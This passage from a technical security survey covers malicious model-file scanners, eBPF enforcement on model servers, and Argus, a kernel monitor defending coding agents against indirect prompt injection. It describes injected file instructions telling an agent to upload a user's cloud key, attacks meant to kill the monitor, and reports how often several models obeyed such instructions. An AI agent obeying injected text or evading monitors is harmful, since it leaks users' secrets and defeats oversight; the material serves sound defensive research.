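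| ModelShield | Call tracing | 0 / 37 | – | – |
| RE-MOAT | Call tracing | – | 0 / 21 | 0 / 0 |

Kellas and colleagues' own test gave similar figures for the four tools it covered. ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, mainly because its denylist doesn't include calls that read or write files.

The restricted loaders' false alarms come from only a few libraries. In the original test, `weights_only` rejected all 95 harmless models from Flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO, but loaded every model from the other 12 libraries. PickleBall rejected 51 models, including 44 YOLO models, most of which failed because their files refer to the same class by inconsistent names. Outside the two YOLO libraries, it rejected 7 of 189 models (3.7%). An administrator should therefore test a restricted loader on the libraries they actually use,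 because the overall rate mostly reflects how many YOLO models the dataset contains.

Fickling's results differ so much between studies that at least one set must depend on how the team ran the tool. Ali and Case report that version 0.1.11 could not parse PyTorch's archive formats and crashed on some instructions. Digregorio and colleagues used version 0.1.7, and their results for it match those for `weights_only` exactly, so they may have used Fickling's restricted loader. In another of Ali and Case's tests, Fickling caught 33 of 41 malicious models from their public scan, so its score of 2 out of 84 on the PickleBall dataset is a poor guide to how well it works in general.

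### Why the tracing tools missed so many files

Ali and Case examined all 37 files that ModelShield missed:

| What happened when the file ran | Files |
|---|---|
| It only printed text | 16 |
| It needed a Python package that the test machine lacked | 5 |
| It wrote a harmless file, such as `p0wn3d.txt` | 4 |
| It called Windows functions or programs, which do not exist on Linux | 4 |
| It failed because of a programming error or a missing file | 4 |
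| It compiled code without running it, opened a debugger, or rebuilt an array | 3 |
| It contained no payload, so the label was wrong | 1 |

When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected all five files that needed them, which reduced its misses to 32. None of those 32 files produced a series of calls that matched ModelShield's patterns.

RE-MOAT's 21 misses under the original labels are similar. Eighteen of the files pass a `print` statement to `eval`. One contains a syntax error, one compiles code without running it, and one tries to run a script that is not in the dataset. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled exactly these 21 files as harmless. This reduced RE-MOAT's misses from 21 to 0 and added 21 false alarms for PickleBall and 19 for ModelScan, although none of the tools' verdicts changed.

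The two tracing tools differ on the four files that wrote something harmless. ModelShield did not flag them because none of its 195 patterns describes writing an unimportant file. RE-MOAT must have flagged them, since they are not among its 21 misses and its allowlist doesn't include the locations they wrote to. An attacker who found a harmful use for an unremarkable location would therefore be more likely to get past ModelShield than RE-MOAT.

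### Should dormant code count as malicious?

Digregorio and colleagues argue that it should not. They are concerned with harm to the host, and printing a message causes none. They point out that `eval` on its own gives an attacker no ability that pickle doesn't already provide. The missing script might have been harmless too. On this view, a tool that flags such files is wrong, and each mistake takes up an analyst's time.

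Kellas and colleagues count these files as malicious because the attacker in their threat model wants to run arbitrary Python code, and a file that prints a greeting through `eval` already does that. An ordinary model doesn't need to print messages this way, and the file's author could later replace the greeting with a shell command.

The five files that needed extra packages are a stronger reason to count dormant code. Their payloads worked and would have run for any user who had installed packages such as `mlflow` or `requests`. Similarly, a Windows payload would run once someone opened the file on Windows. Ali and Case conclude that scanners are still needed for payloads that never run during a test.

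Whether a tool should flag a suspicious instruction that has not run depends on the decision the tool supports. An administrator deciding whether to admit a file to a server has good reason to refuse one that contains such an instruction, because little is lost by rejecting a model that exists only to print a message. For a monitor on a running server, code that has not run is not yet an incident. RE-MOAT's perfect score under its own labels is good evidence for using it to monitor running servers and weaker evidence for using it to screen files.

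### Why DynaHug flagged every file

DynaHug classified all 336 files as malicious. Ali and Case attribute the false positives to its training data, because the classifier they used was trained only on text-generation models. A quarter of the harmless files in the dataset are YOLO image models, and others process speech, so it is unsurprising that many looked unusual to the classifier.

The test machine may also have contributed. Nambiar and colleagues note that strace's output varies with the software environment and hardware. A machine with more processor cores or a different version of PyTorch might start more threads, and thread-related calls strongly influence DynaHug's verdicts.

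A change of this kind could affect DynaHug's score for every file. With the published settings, a difference of ten standard deviations in the count of a single call reduces the similarity to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. If the new machine shifts one count that far for every load, all the similarities are practically zero and every model gets the same negative score. Ali and Case saw something like this when they tested DynaHug on the 41 malicious models and a harmless PyTorch model that they added. It gave every input the same confidence score.

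The result gives little indication of how DynaHug would perform after retraining on the machine that runs it. Nambiar and colleagues' own tests don't settle the question either, because they included only 23 files from the PickleBall dataset. Anyone who adopts DynaHug should expect to collect new training traces for each environment, and probably again after a major upgrade.

### A check on 10,000 public models

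Ali and Case ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 of the models from their public scan to compare the tools on a public site, where malicious models are rare. At least one scanner flagged 565 models. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and found 8 malicious ones.

The scanners' combined precision was therefore 8/565, or 1.4%. An analyst would get about 70 false alarms for each malicious model detected. The scanners raised these false alarms because harmless models also use functions on the denylists. They flagged only 5.6% of the harmless models, but there were so many harmless models that the false alarms far outnumbered the real detections.

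ModelShield detected 5 of the 8. Two of the others crashed the framework's parser before their payloads could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it, so it matched no pattern. RE-MOAT might have caught this one, because it can flag a read even when no other suspicious call accompanies it.

If these 10,000 models were typical, ModelShield would miss about 3 malicious models in every 10,000. At that rate, its scan of 105,000 Hugging Face models, which found 41 malicious ones, would have missed roughly 30 more. Three misses are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the 41 may not be a complete count. Ali and Case do not report how many malicious models ModelShield found among the 9,435 that no scanner flagged, so readers can't tell from this check how many attacks the scanners missed.

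### Scanning first and tracing only what is flagged

Tracing is slow, so an obvious economy is to run the scanners first and trace only the models they flag. ModelShield took an average of 17.8 seconds per model. The four scanners' average times add up to 12.5 seconds, of which Fickling and ModelAudit account for 5.8. For the 10,000 models, run one at a time, this gives:

| Procedure | Scanning | Tracing | Total |
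|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every model | None | 49.4 hours | 49.4 hours |
| Run all four scanners, then trace the 565 flagged models | 34.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 37.5 hours |
| Run Fickling and ModelAudit, then trace the models they flag | 16.1 hours | At most 2.8 hours | At most 18.9 hours |

Running all four scanners saves only 24% of the time because scanning takes so long. A site that already scans every upload, such as Hugging Face, would need only 2.8 extra hours for tracing instead of 49.4, a 94% reduction. These figures assume that flagged models take about as long to trace as the others.

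Using only Fickling and ModelAudit saves at least 62% and would have missed none of the 41 malicious models from the public scan. Fickling flagged all 19 in raw pickle format, and ModelAudit flagged all 22 in other formats. Ali and Case write that some of the 41 escaped every scanner, but this breakdown implies that none did. The comparison still favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that it detected.

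Tracing only the models that scanners flag would miss attacks that the scanners cannot read. Of the 29 evasion variants that Ali and Case tested, five hide a pickle payload inside a compressed Joblib file, a format common for models built with the scikit-learn library. ModelShield detected all five, but all four scanners missed them.

ModelAudit flagged all four TensorAbuse attacks, but Ali and Case did not count this as detection because ModelAudit also flags harmless models that contain the same operations. Such a flag would be enough reason to trace a model, although the harmless models would be traced too.

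An administrator who lets a clean trace overrule the scanners would admit the three malicious models that ModelShield missed in the 10,000-model check. Two of those crashed, so a cautious procedure would send any model that crashes or times out to a person for review. It should do the same when a scanner fails. ModelAudit hung indefinitely on three of the 41 malicious models, and treating a hang as "nothing found" would give attackers an easy way to evade detection.

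Choosing which files to trace by their format, instead of by the scanners' verdicts, may be a better way to save time. The administrator would trace every file whose format can run code, including the compressed Joblib files, and would scan weight-only files such as SafeTensors without tracing them. Nobody has measured how much time this would save, which would depend on how many of the models use weight-only formats.

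### Combining defences on a live service

Checking files before deployment does not stop an attack on the server itself. The Triton attack needs no model file. The Ollama leak does use one, but it is in GGUF, a format considered safe under most advice. A service that accepts network requests therefore needs defences inside the application as well as checks on its models.

Authentication would have stopped strangers from using Ollama's model-creation and push requests. Input checks address the flaws more directly. Ollama's fix compares each array's declared size with the length of the file, and a similar check in Triton could have prevented clients from registering a memory region that belonged to the server. But an authorised user can still load a malicious model, and developers can only check for problems they have thought of.

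Safe formats and restricted loaders protect against malicious files, but many services still depend on pickle. In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models, and 21% offered no other format, according to Kellas and colleagues. Even when a developer releases a language model in SafeTensors, people who fine-tune it sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. Digregorio and colleagues recommend scanners to reject known attacks with little overhead, restricted loaders to block particular dangerous functions, and tracing for new attacks, misuse of the framework's own operations, and payloads that don't run until inference.

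Sandboxing limits what a compromised process can reach. A container with no cloud keys and no outgoing network access gives an attacker little to steal and no direct way to send it out. But the process still needs its model and its users' requests, so an attacker who controls it can read both and may be able to return them in ordinary responses.

These defences also make call monitoring more precise, because each one narrows what the server normally does. If an administrator installs all of an Ollama server's models in advance, disables cloud models, and uses a proxy to block requests to create or push models, normal operation doesn't require the server to write new model files or connect to outside addresses. Alerts on either should therefore produce few false alarms. If some users do need to push models, the monitor can compare each outgoing connection with the proxy's log. A connection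 with no matching request suggests that someone has bypassed the proxy or is running code inside the server.

The table applies this reasoning to the attacks described so far. No study has tested all five defences together.

| Defence | What it can prevent | What it can reveal | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Strangers creating or pushing models on Ollama, or registering memory regions on Triton | Which account sent each request, and failed logins | A malicious model that an authorised user loads; requests made with a stolen password |
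| Input checks | The oversized array in the Ollama leak; registration of Triton's private memory region | Rejected requests, if the server logs them | Flaws that the developers did not anticipate |
| Safe formats and restricted loaders | Most pickle payloads that run during loading | The forbidden function that a rejected file tried to use | Attacks on the server; flaws in the loader; misuse of permitted operations |
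| Sandboxing | Reading keys outside the sandbox; connecting to an attacker's machine | Refused operations, if the sandbox logs them | Theft or alteration of data that the process needs for its work |
| Call monitoring | Nothing, if it only records | Shells, credential-file reads, unfamiliar connections and unexpected file writes | Changes and leaks within the process's memory; harmful use of calls that the server normally makes |

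## Blocking calls in a running process: vigil and Argus

ModelTracer, DynaHug, RE-MOAT and ModelShield only record what a model does, which is enough for a scanner. To prevent theft on a live server, an administrator needs a program that can block calls.

vigil and Argus both do this with eBPF. vigil enforces fixed rules on model servers and on agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands and edit files. Argus protects only agents and derives its rules from each user's task.

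### Why refusal belongs at an LSM hook

An eBPF program attached to a tracepoint can't block a system call, and the kernel has usually finished the call by the time the monitor reads the record of it. The monitor can then kill the process, but the process may already have read a private key and sent it elsewhere.

An eBPF program can also kill the process from inside the kernel by sending SIGKILL, a signal that no process can ignore, but this may not stop the call in progress. According to *Enforcement*, part of the documentation for the open-source eBPF security tool Tetragon, a SIGKILL sent during a `write` call is not guaranteed to keep the data out of the file, only to end the process before it can act on the result. Haesbaert, writing for the security company Elastic, considered killing processes that call `openat`, but only where LSM hooks are unavailable.

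An LSM hook avoids this problem because it runs before the operation takes effect. If the eBPF program attached to the hook returns an error code instead of 0, the process gets an ordinary error, which well-written software can handle. The hook also uses the kernel's copy of the network address or the kernel's object for the file, so it avoids the race that affects tracepoint programs.

SELinux and AppArmor, two established Linux security modules, also use these hooks. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* explains that an administrator can attach such a program to a single cgroup, the kernel's grouping of processes on which containers rely, but the return values are then reversed, so 0 refuses and 1 allows. A rule copied from the whole machine to one container would therefore permit what it should block.

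The hooks for opening files and making connections control only new requests, so a server can keep using any file or connection it opened before the administrator loaded the eBPF program.

### How vigil refuses a call

The Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes vigil, which that Canadian research institute developed. Each program that vigil watches has a profile, a text file of what it may and may not do. vigil applies the profile in five steps:

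1. The profile gives the name of the program to watch, such as `ollama`, in at most 15 characters. When a process starts a program of that name, an eBPF program adds the process's ID to a BPF map.
2. When a watched process creates a child, another eBPF program adds the child's ID. It removes each ID when the process ends.
3. When a process opens a file, makes a connection or starts a program, an eBPF program at the matching LSM hook consults a map of blocked paths or blocked IPv4 addresses.
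4. If it finds a match, it returns the permission error, and the process never receives the file, connection or new program.
5. A record of the event passes through the ring buffer to vigil's daemon, a program that runs in the background. The daemon compares the event with the profile and writes one line to the audit log.

vigil follows process IDs because agents and servers often start programs such as `python3` or `git`, which unrelated software also uses. Linux eventually gives an old ID to a new process, so removing finished ones is important. In a monitor that only records, an outdated ID would clutter the log, but in vigil it could make an unrelated program fail. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a way to avoid the problem: they store the mark in memory that the kernel attaches to the process and frees when the process ends.

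The three hooks leave some gaps. A process can send a UDP packet without first connecting the socket, and deleting or renaming a file goes through other hooks.

The installation instructions add `lsm=bpf` to the kernel's start-up options, but this option replaces the whole list of optional security modules. Copying the line unchanged may therefore switch off AppArmor or SELinux. Adding `bpf` to the existing list avoids this.

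### An Ollama profile with two connections

Suppose a company runs Ollama and keeps approved models on its own registry at 10.0.5.20. An administrator might write this profile in vigil's format:

```
name: ollama-internal
default_policy: deny
entry_comm: ollama
denied_paths:
  - /etc/shadow
  - /srv/keys/**
allowed_networks:
  - 127.0.0.0/8      # this machine
  - 10.0.5.0/24      # the company's registry
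allowed_commands:
  - ollama
```

When an employee asks for a new model, Ollama calls `connect` with the registry's address. The kernel copies the address and runs the eBPF program at `socket_connect`. The process is on the watched list and the address is in a permitted network, so the program returns 0 and the download begins. Employees' connections to Ollama don't need an entry in the permitted networks, because this hook doesn't run when the server accepts a connection.

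Later, a stranger exploits CVE-2026-7482 and tells Ollama to push the resulting file to 203.0.113.9. With a default policy of deny, vigil should refuse. The `connect` call fails, Ollama reports that the push failed, and the stolen memory stays on the company's disk. In the format of the sample in the Vector Institute's *vigil*, the audit record would look like this:

```
{"ts":"2026-12-04T10:15:02Z","pid":4120,"event":"connect",
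 "dst":"203.0.113.9","action":"BLOCKED","framework":"ollama"}
```

The record lists the process and destination but not the client that requested the push, so the administrator would have to match the time against Ollama's log.

The published design leaves unclear whether vigil blocks the first connection to an unlisted address. The profile lists permitted networks, but the hook checks a map of blocked addresses, and the Vector Institute's diagram shows the daemon evaluating an event before it writes the block to the map. If vigil handles unlisted addresses in that order, the first connection to one could succeed, which is enough for a theft, and only later ones fail. The map's name also suggests that it covers only IPv4. An administrator should therefore test the profile with unlisted IPv4 and IPv6 addresses before relying on it.

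A company that downloads models from Ollama's public registry would need a looser profile. Elastic's detection rule *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain* treats 14 domain-name patterns as normal for Ollama, including GitHub's and several belonging to the hosting company Cloudflare. An attacker can also rent storage from Cloudflare, and data sent there would go to an approved name.

### Which vigil profiles exist

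The Vector Institute's two pages differ on which profiles are available. The main page lists profiles for Ollama and for two agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, as available, and marks those for the inference servers vLLM and llama.cpp as "coming soon". The architecture diagram shows the vLLM and llama.cpp profiles as already built in, along with one for LiteLLM, which passes requests to other model services. The main page is probably the better guide because it gives a status for each profile, while the diagram may show the intended design. Running `vigil profile list` would show which profiles an installed copy has.

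vLLM may be harder to support than Ollama. People often start it through the Python interpreter, in which case Linux may record the process's name as `python3`, a name far too common to identify a model server.

The design of vigil relies on well-understood kernel features, but the project's pages contain no test results. No one seems to have independently measured how many attacks it stops or how often it interferes with a healthy server.

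### The same rule in Falco and Tetragon

General security tools can also monitor where a model server connects. Falco, an open-source monitor, checks system calls against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. One of its default rules matches any outgoing connection to a destination that is not on a list of permitted addresses, networks and domain names. The administrator at the company above would enter the same two networks and limit the rule to Ollama's container.

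However, Falco's developers disable this rule by default, class it as deprecated, and warn in *Default Rules* that it "absolutely requires profiling your environment beforehand" and can produce a lot of noise. Some of the 25 rules they class as stable are better matches for an attacker who runs code. One reports a shell started by the model server, if the administrator has listed the server among programs that shouldn't start one. Another reports a trusted program that reads a sensitive file after startup. The only likely sign of the Ollama leak is the unfamiliar destination, which would trigger neither rule. A default Falco installation would probably miss it.

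Tetragon can act on the rule as well as report it. Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* includes a policy for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on groups of machines, that kills any process connecting to an address outside the group. In the demonstration, the download program `curl` dies when it contacts an outside website, while a connection inside the group works normally. iximiuz Labs' *Exploring Tetragon*, a tutorial, shows how to attach a rule to `tcp_connect`, the kernel function that begins a TCP connection. Adapted for Ollama, the rule would be, in outline:

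```
at tcp_connect, in Ollama's container:
    if the destination is outside 127.0.0.0/8 and 10.0.5.0/24:
        record the event
        send SIGKILL            (leave this out to observe only)
```

Killing `curl` ends only one download, but the Ollama server handles a push itself, so killing that process would cut off every user and unload the model. The attacker could then repeat the request each time the server restarted. Tetragon can return an error instead of killing the process, but generally only from system calls and security-check functions. The administrator would therefore have to move the rule from `tcp_connect` to the function behind the LSM hook.

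| Tool and setting | What happens to the push | What happens to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Falco, with the rule enabled | It succeeds, and an alert follows | Nothing |
| Tetragon, killing the process | The server dies before it can send the file | They lose their connections until the server restarts |
| Tetragon, returning an error | It fails | Nothing |
| vigil, if it refuses the first connection | It fails | Nothing |

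### Why agents need different rules

A plain inference server makes much the same calls whatever its users ask. Whether the prompt is about tax law or stealing passwords, the server computes an answer and sends it back through the same socket. One profile can therefore cover all users, and starting a shell or opening an unfamiliar connection stands out.

An agent's calls depend on its task. It routinely starts shells, edits files and downloads packages, and it may read an SSH key because its user asked for help with a login problem. It often sends its prompts to a remote service instead of hosting a model. vigil's profiles reflect this difference, as the one for Ollama denies by default, while those for Claude Code and Gemini CLI allow by default. Similarly, Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, which covers agents among other AI programs, permits more than 30 domain-name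 patterns, including those of Google, Microsoft and two package registries.

This makes agents hard to protect from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or search result that the agent will read. If the model follows them, the agent runs the attacker's commands with the user's privileges. The resulting calls may be identical to those of a legitimate task, so a monitor needs the user's request to distinguish them.

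### How Argus holds and judges a call

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which uses a uprobe to obtain the user's task. When the agent sends a request to its model, it passes the text to `SSL_write`, a library function that encrypts it, and Argus copies the text just before encryption. Argus accepts a passage as the user's task only if the same text also reached the agent through the command line, the terminal or another trusted channel, so it would reject text from a web page.

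A language model then lists the files and hosts that the task mentions and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any target that doesn't appear word for word in the task. It also drops permission to change or delete a file unless the user's own words support it.

Kashyap and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test in `~/proj`. A file there contains hidden instructions to upload the user's Amazon cloud key. Argus lets the agent read and edit files in the folder and contact a package registry on the administrator's allowlist. When `cat` reads the cloud key, Argus permits the read but marks the process as having touched a secret. The mark passes through a pipe to `curl`, which tries to connect to the attacker's machine.

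At this point Argus pauses the connection while it decides whether to allow it. The eBPF program at the LSM hook stops all of `curl`'s threads and returns a special code that makes the kernel abandon the call and repeat it when the process resumes. During the pause, Argus's daemon looks for the destination in the list of what the task permits, first under the exact name and then after resolving alternative names. If neither lookup finds it, Argus queries a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, about whether the operation fits the task. Argus then allows the connection only if the model returns an approval with a confidence of at least 0.7.

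If the answer is yes, the daemon writes a one-time permission to a map and resumes the process, and the repeated call passes the hook. Here the answer is no, so Argus kills `curl` and any processes it started. The agent's command fails, but the agent can continue with the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

Argus holds network traffic, changes to files outside the working folder and approved caches, and deletion of files that existed before the session. It denies signals to processes outside the agent's process tree. It lets the agent read files, start programs and write inside the working folder immediately.

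### How well Argus did

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on ORBIT, a set of tasks they built because no existing test checked attacks against a record of system calls. Several earlier tests only simulate an agent's tools, while LivePI runs real agents but lacks such a record. ORBIT gives a real agent a real shell and contains 126 attacks in nine groups, plus 43 harmless tasks. Each attack tries to leave a specific trace, such as a file or network event. The researchers counted an attack as successful if its trace appeared in any of five runs, whether or not Argus raised an alarm.

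Fifteen of the attacks try to kill Argus itself. Kashyap and colleagues appear to include these in only one overall figure, GPT-5.1's success rate with Argus. The table uses the results for each group and leaves these fifteen out, so it covers 111 attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 (97.3%) | 49 (44.1%) | 0 of 43 |
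| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (55.9%) | 31 (27.9%) | 2 of 43 (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 (8.1%) | 0 | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 (56.8%) | 41 (36.9%) | 12 of 43 (27.9%) |

The published success rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus is 38.9%. Kashyap and colleagues also report that an average of 74.1% of attacks failed under Argus, but this includes attacks that the models refused on their own. Across the four models, Argus halved the number of successful attacks, from 242 to 121.

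Argus worked best where the attack had to run an unusual command or send a credential somewhere. Of the 121 attacks that still succeeded, 88 relied on instructions hidden in files, search results and web pages, and these attacks made the same kinds of reads and web requests as ordinary tasks. Another 14 put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which Argus trusts by design. GPT-5.1 followed the instruction in 14 of the 15 attacks of this kind.

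Six attacks tested Argus's rules for permitting connections. Three succeeded against both GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, with or without Argus. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, two succeeded without Argus and three with it. Six cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they give no reason to expect Argus to give much protection against an attacker who has studied its rules. None of the 15 attacks on the monitor switched it off.

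The comparison with other defences used GPT-5.1, the model that obeyed hidden instructions most often:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that failed | False alarms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% | – | 98.4% |
| Delimiters | Marks outside text as untrusted | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction Prevention | Tells the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 3.6% | 0% | 100% |
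| DataSentinel | Screens documents with a trained classifier | 22.2% | 20.9% | 100% |
| CaMeL | Restricts which tools the agent may use on which data | 54.8% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
| Argus | Holds and judges system calls | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |

Argus stopped eight more of the 126 attacks than CaMeL did. Its total includes the 15 attacks on Argus itself, all of which it stopped for this model. Its advantage in completed tasks is much larger and better supported. CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the agent around it, whereas Argus attaches to an existing agent in about 21 milliseconds.

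Zero false alarms in 43 tasks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The 12 false alarms with GLM-5.2 better indicate what could go wrong. Five came from the five harmless web tasks, where the agent found addresses that the user had never mentioned.

### Learning and updating a profile

An administrator can build a model server's profile by running the server under a monitor that only records, listing the distinct files, programs and destinations that appear, and deciding which to permit. The recording has to last long enough to include rare events, such as the first load of each model or a restart after a crash. It should also start from a clean installation in a test environment, because if an intruder is already inside the server, the intruder's calls will become part of the profile.

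The profile then needs maintenance. *AI Runtime Integrity*, a talk abstract by Cherukuri, points out that one vLLM or SGLang service depends on many parts, from the weights and any adapters to Python packages and the kernel modules that drive the GPU. Upgrading any of these could add a file or helper program that the old profile forbids. One sensible routine is to store the profile with the server's container image, run each new image against test requests in recording mode, and have a person review the differences before release. Letting the profile update itself on the live server would avoid this work, but a patient attacker could teach it to accept almost anything.

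### What a wrong refusal costs

Wrongly blocking a call on a live server can interrupt the service, whereas a scanner's false alarm takes up an analyst's time. The damage depends on which call is blocked. If vigil blocks a connection that only reports usage statistics, users may not notice, but if it blocks a shared library that the framework needs, the model won't load, and restarting the server won't help until someone corrects the profile.

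Argus's methods would be riskier on an inference server than they are on an agent. Argus stops every thread of a process while it waits for a verdict. Stopping `curl` delays one command, but stopping a server would freeze every user's request, possibly while another language model produces the verdict. Argus also kills a held process if no verdict arrives in time, and held processes stay stopped if the daemon crashes, so a fault in the monitor could take down the service.

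Even for agents, the evidence that wrong refusals do little harm is incomplete. Kashyap and colleagues found that task completion fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but their detailed results cover only completion during attacks. They don't show how many of the 12 harmless GLM-5.2 tasks that had false alarms were completed.

### Observing before enforcing

These drawbacks are a strong reason to test a rule in recording mode first. Wazuh, a security-software company, gives the order as "collect, tune, then enforce" and never enforces by default. Tetragon's *Enforcement Mode* explains that an administrator can load a policy in monitoring mode, which records matches but skips the blocking actions, and later switch it to enforcement without editing it. CoreWeave, a cloud provider for AI companies, has its customers begin with a policy that only records which programs run.

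The observation period needed depends on how often the server makes the call. If a rule would have refused none of 3,000 harmless connections, the true rate of wrong refusals is probably below 1 in 1,000. A server that makes 200 outgoing connections a day would take 15 days to make 3,000. The estimate holds only while the server keeps behaving the same way, so the count should restart after a major upgrade.

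An attack during the observation period would succeed. An administrator can reduce this risk by immediately enforcing the rules that forbid things the server has no legitimate reason to do. An Ollama server never needs to read `/etc/shadow`, and Triton's C++ core should not need a shell while it answers requests. The observation period matters most for the rule on outgoing connections, because the permitted destinations differ from one company to the next. That rule is also the one that would stop the Ollama leak, so a server that can't yet enforce it should at least run the patched version.

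## Tracing library calls: AgentSight and eACGM

The uprobe that Argus places on `SSL_write` would also work on an inference server that encrypts its own connections. On a Triton server, for example, a monitor could use it to search outgoing error messages for the name of the private memory region before the server encrypts them. System calls would expose only the encrypted messages.

System calls show even less about work on a GPU. The record of an `ioctl` call contains a command number for the driver, not the name of an operation. According to a design document from gVisor, a container sandbox, the data generally travels separately, through memory that the driver provides. The command numbers are still somewhat useful to a defender. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the sandbox permits only a limited set of them, which its developers compiled by running many GPU workloads.

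A monitor can get more detail by putting uprobes on CUDA, NVIDIA's library for running programs on its GPUs. *Auto-instrumentation for GPU performance using eBPF* (Agarwal and Grcevski, 2025) describes a tool that probes `cudaLaunchKernel`, which starts a function on the GPU, and `cudaMemcpy`, which copies data. The probes record these requests, but not what the GPU then does.

Two systems build on probes of this kind. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links an agent's encrypted conversation with its model to the processes and files that the agent then uses. *eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) traces GPU, Python and communication-library calls to find performance faults. Neither was designed to detect the takeover of a model-hosting process, so both are relevant here mainly for the information they collect.

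### How a uprobe finds its function

The kernel needs a file and an offset within it to set a uprobe, as in Dronamraju's zsh example. It puts a breakpoint instruction at that offset, and the eBPF program runs whenever a watched process reaches the breakpoint.

Administrators usually give a function name and let a tool calculate the offset. Maguire, in *libbpf*, describes how the widely used library libbpf does this. It looks up the function's address by name in the file's symbol table. That address is already the right offset if the function is in a shared library, but for an ordinary program libbpf subtracts the program's base address.

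Choosing the file is harder, because programs get their encryption code from different places. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, describes a system that holds an agent's network connections until a separate program approves them. To read what the agent sends, it has to find the function that writes data under TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It supports three arrangements:

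| Where the encryption code is | File to probe | Function | Registers with the text's address and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared OpenSSL library | `libssl.so` | `SSL_write` | `rsi`, `rdx` |
| OpenSSL, or Google's variant BoringSSL, inside the program | The program itself | `SSL_write` | `rsi`, `rdx` |
| Go's standard library, inside the program | The program itself | `crypto/tls.(*Conn).Write` | `rbx`, `rcx` |

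A probe on `libssl.so` would therefore record nothing from a server like Ollama, which is written mainly in Go. Rustls, an encryption library for Rust programs, also needs its own probe.

Gopalakrishna's system closes the connection if it cannot match readable text to an encrypted message in time, so a missing probe soon becomes obvious. A monitor that only records lacks this safeguard. The method also assumes that the process uses its encryption library normally. Code under an attacker's control could bypass the library and do its own encryption, so Gopalakrishna treats text capture as a defence against hostile input to an agent running trusted code, not against hostile code.

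### When an update breaks the probe

eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes how AgentSight's developers lost sight of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Earlier versions loaded `libssl.so`, where a standard probe worked. Version 2.1.39 was a single 213 MB program with BoringSSL inside it, and its makers had stripped the encryption functions' names from the symbol table. The old probe recorded nothing, and an attempt to attach by name failed.

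The new version runs on Bun, an open-source JavaScript runtime whose developers publish a build with its symbols intact. The AgentSight team found three encryption functions in that build, copied the first 19 to 26 bytes of each, and searched for the same bytes in Claude Code. `SSL_read` and `SSL_do_handshake` each matched once, but `SSL_write` matched 13 times because many functions begin with the same instructions.

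The distance between `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` identified which of the 13 matches was `SSL_write`. In Bun's published build, `SSL_write` starts 3,232 bytes (0xca0) after `SSL_read`. In Claude Code, `SSL_read` was at offset 0x5c38e80, so `SSL_write` should have been at 0x5c39b20, and one of the matches was at exactly that offset. The repair depended on a closely matching build with symbols, which the makers of a closed-source program may not publish. Another version of BoringSSL could also change the bytes again.

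The team had also set the monitor to record only threads named `claude`, but the traffic came from a thread named `HTTP Client`. After the team removed that filter, a 60-second recording contained usage statistics but no conversation. The team spent a long time investigating a suspected second encryption path before finding that nobody had sent the agent a new message during the recording. A later attempt captured 12 conversation requests.

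An empty log can mean that the probe is in the wrong place, a filter is wrong, or nothing happened. An administrator can tell these apart by sending a known test message after every upgrade and checking that it appears.

A probe can also run at the right moment but return wrong data. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a performance monitor that Alibaba runs across more than 80,000 GPUs. The monitor probes NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and reads an internal structure to identify which group of GPUs a call belongs to. The positions of the fields in that structure depend on the NCCL version, so the team stored the layouts for versions 2.14 to 2.21 and has to add another whenever the layout changes. With an outdated layout, the probe could return a plausible but wrong number.

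A program's developers can avoid much of this by adding fixed markers for tracing tools. Polar Signals' *Continuous NVIDIA CUDA Profiling In Production* (2025) describes a small library that CUDA loads into a process when the administrator sets an environment variable. The library receives reports from NVIDIA's profiling interface and passes them to eBPF through these markers. This is more stable than probing CUDA's functions, but the library runs inside the monitored process, where an attacker could disable it or feed it false reports. This risk hardly matters for performance work, but it makes the library poorly suited to detecting compromise.

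### How AgentSight matches text to actions

AgentSight collects two streams of events. Uprobes on `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` copy the agent's requests to its model and the model's replies. The replies often arrive in small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles. Other eBPF programs record new processes, file opens and network connections. They discard events from outside the agent's process tree before those events leave the kernel.

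AgentSight uses three clues to decide whether a reply caused an action: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call's arguments. In an invented example, a reply containing the command `cat /etc/passwd` arrives at 10.0 seconds:

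| Event | Descends from the agent | Inside the time window | Arguments match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 s: the agent's child runs `cat /etc/passwd` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10.2 s: an unrelated backup program opens `/etc/passwd` | No | Yes | Yes |
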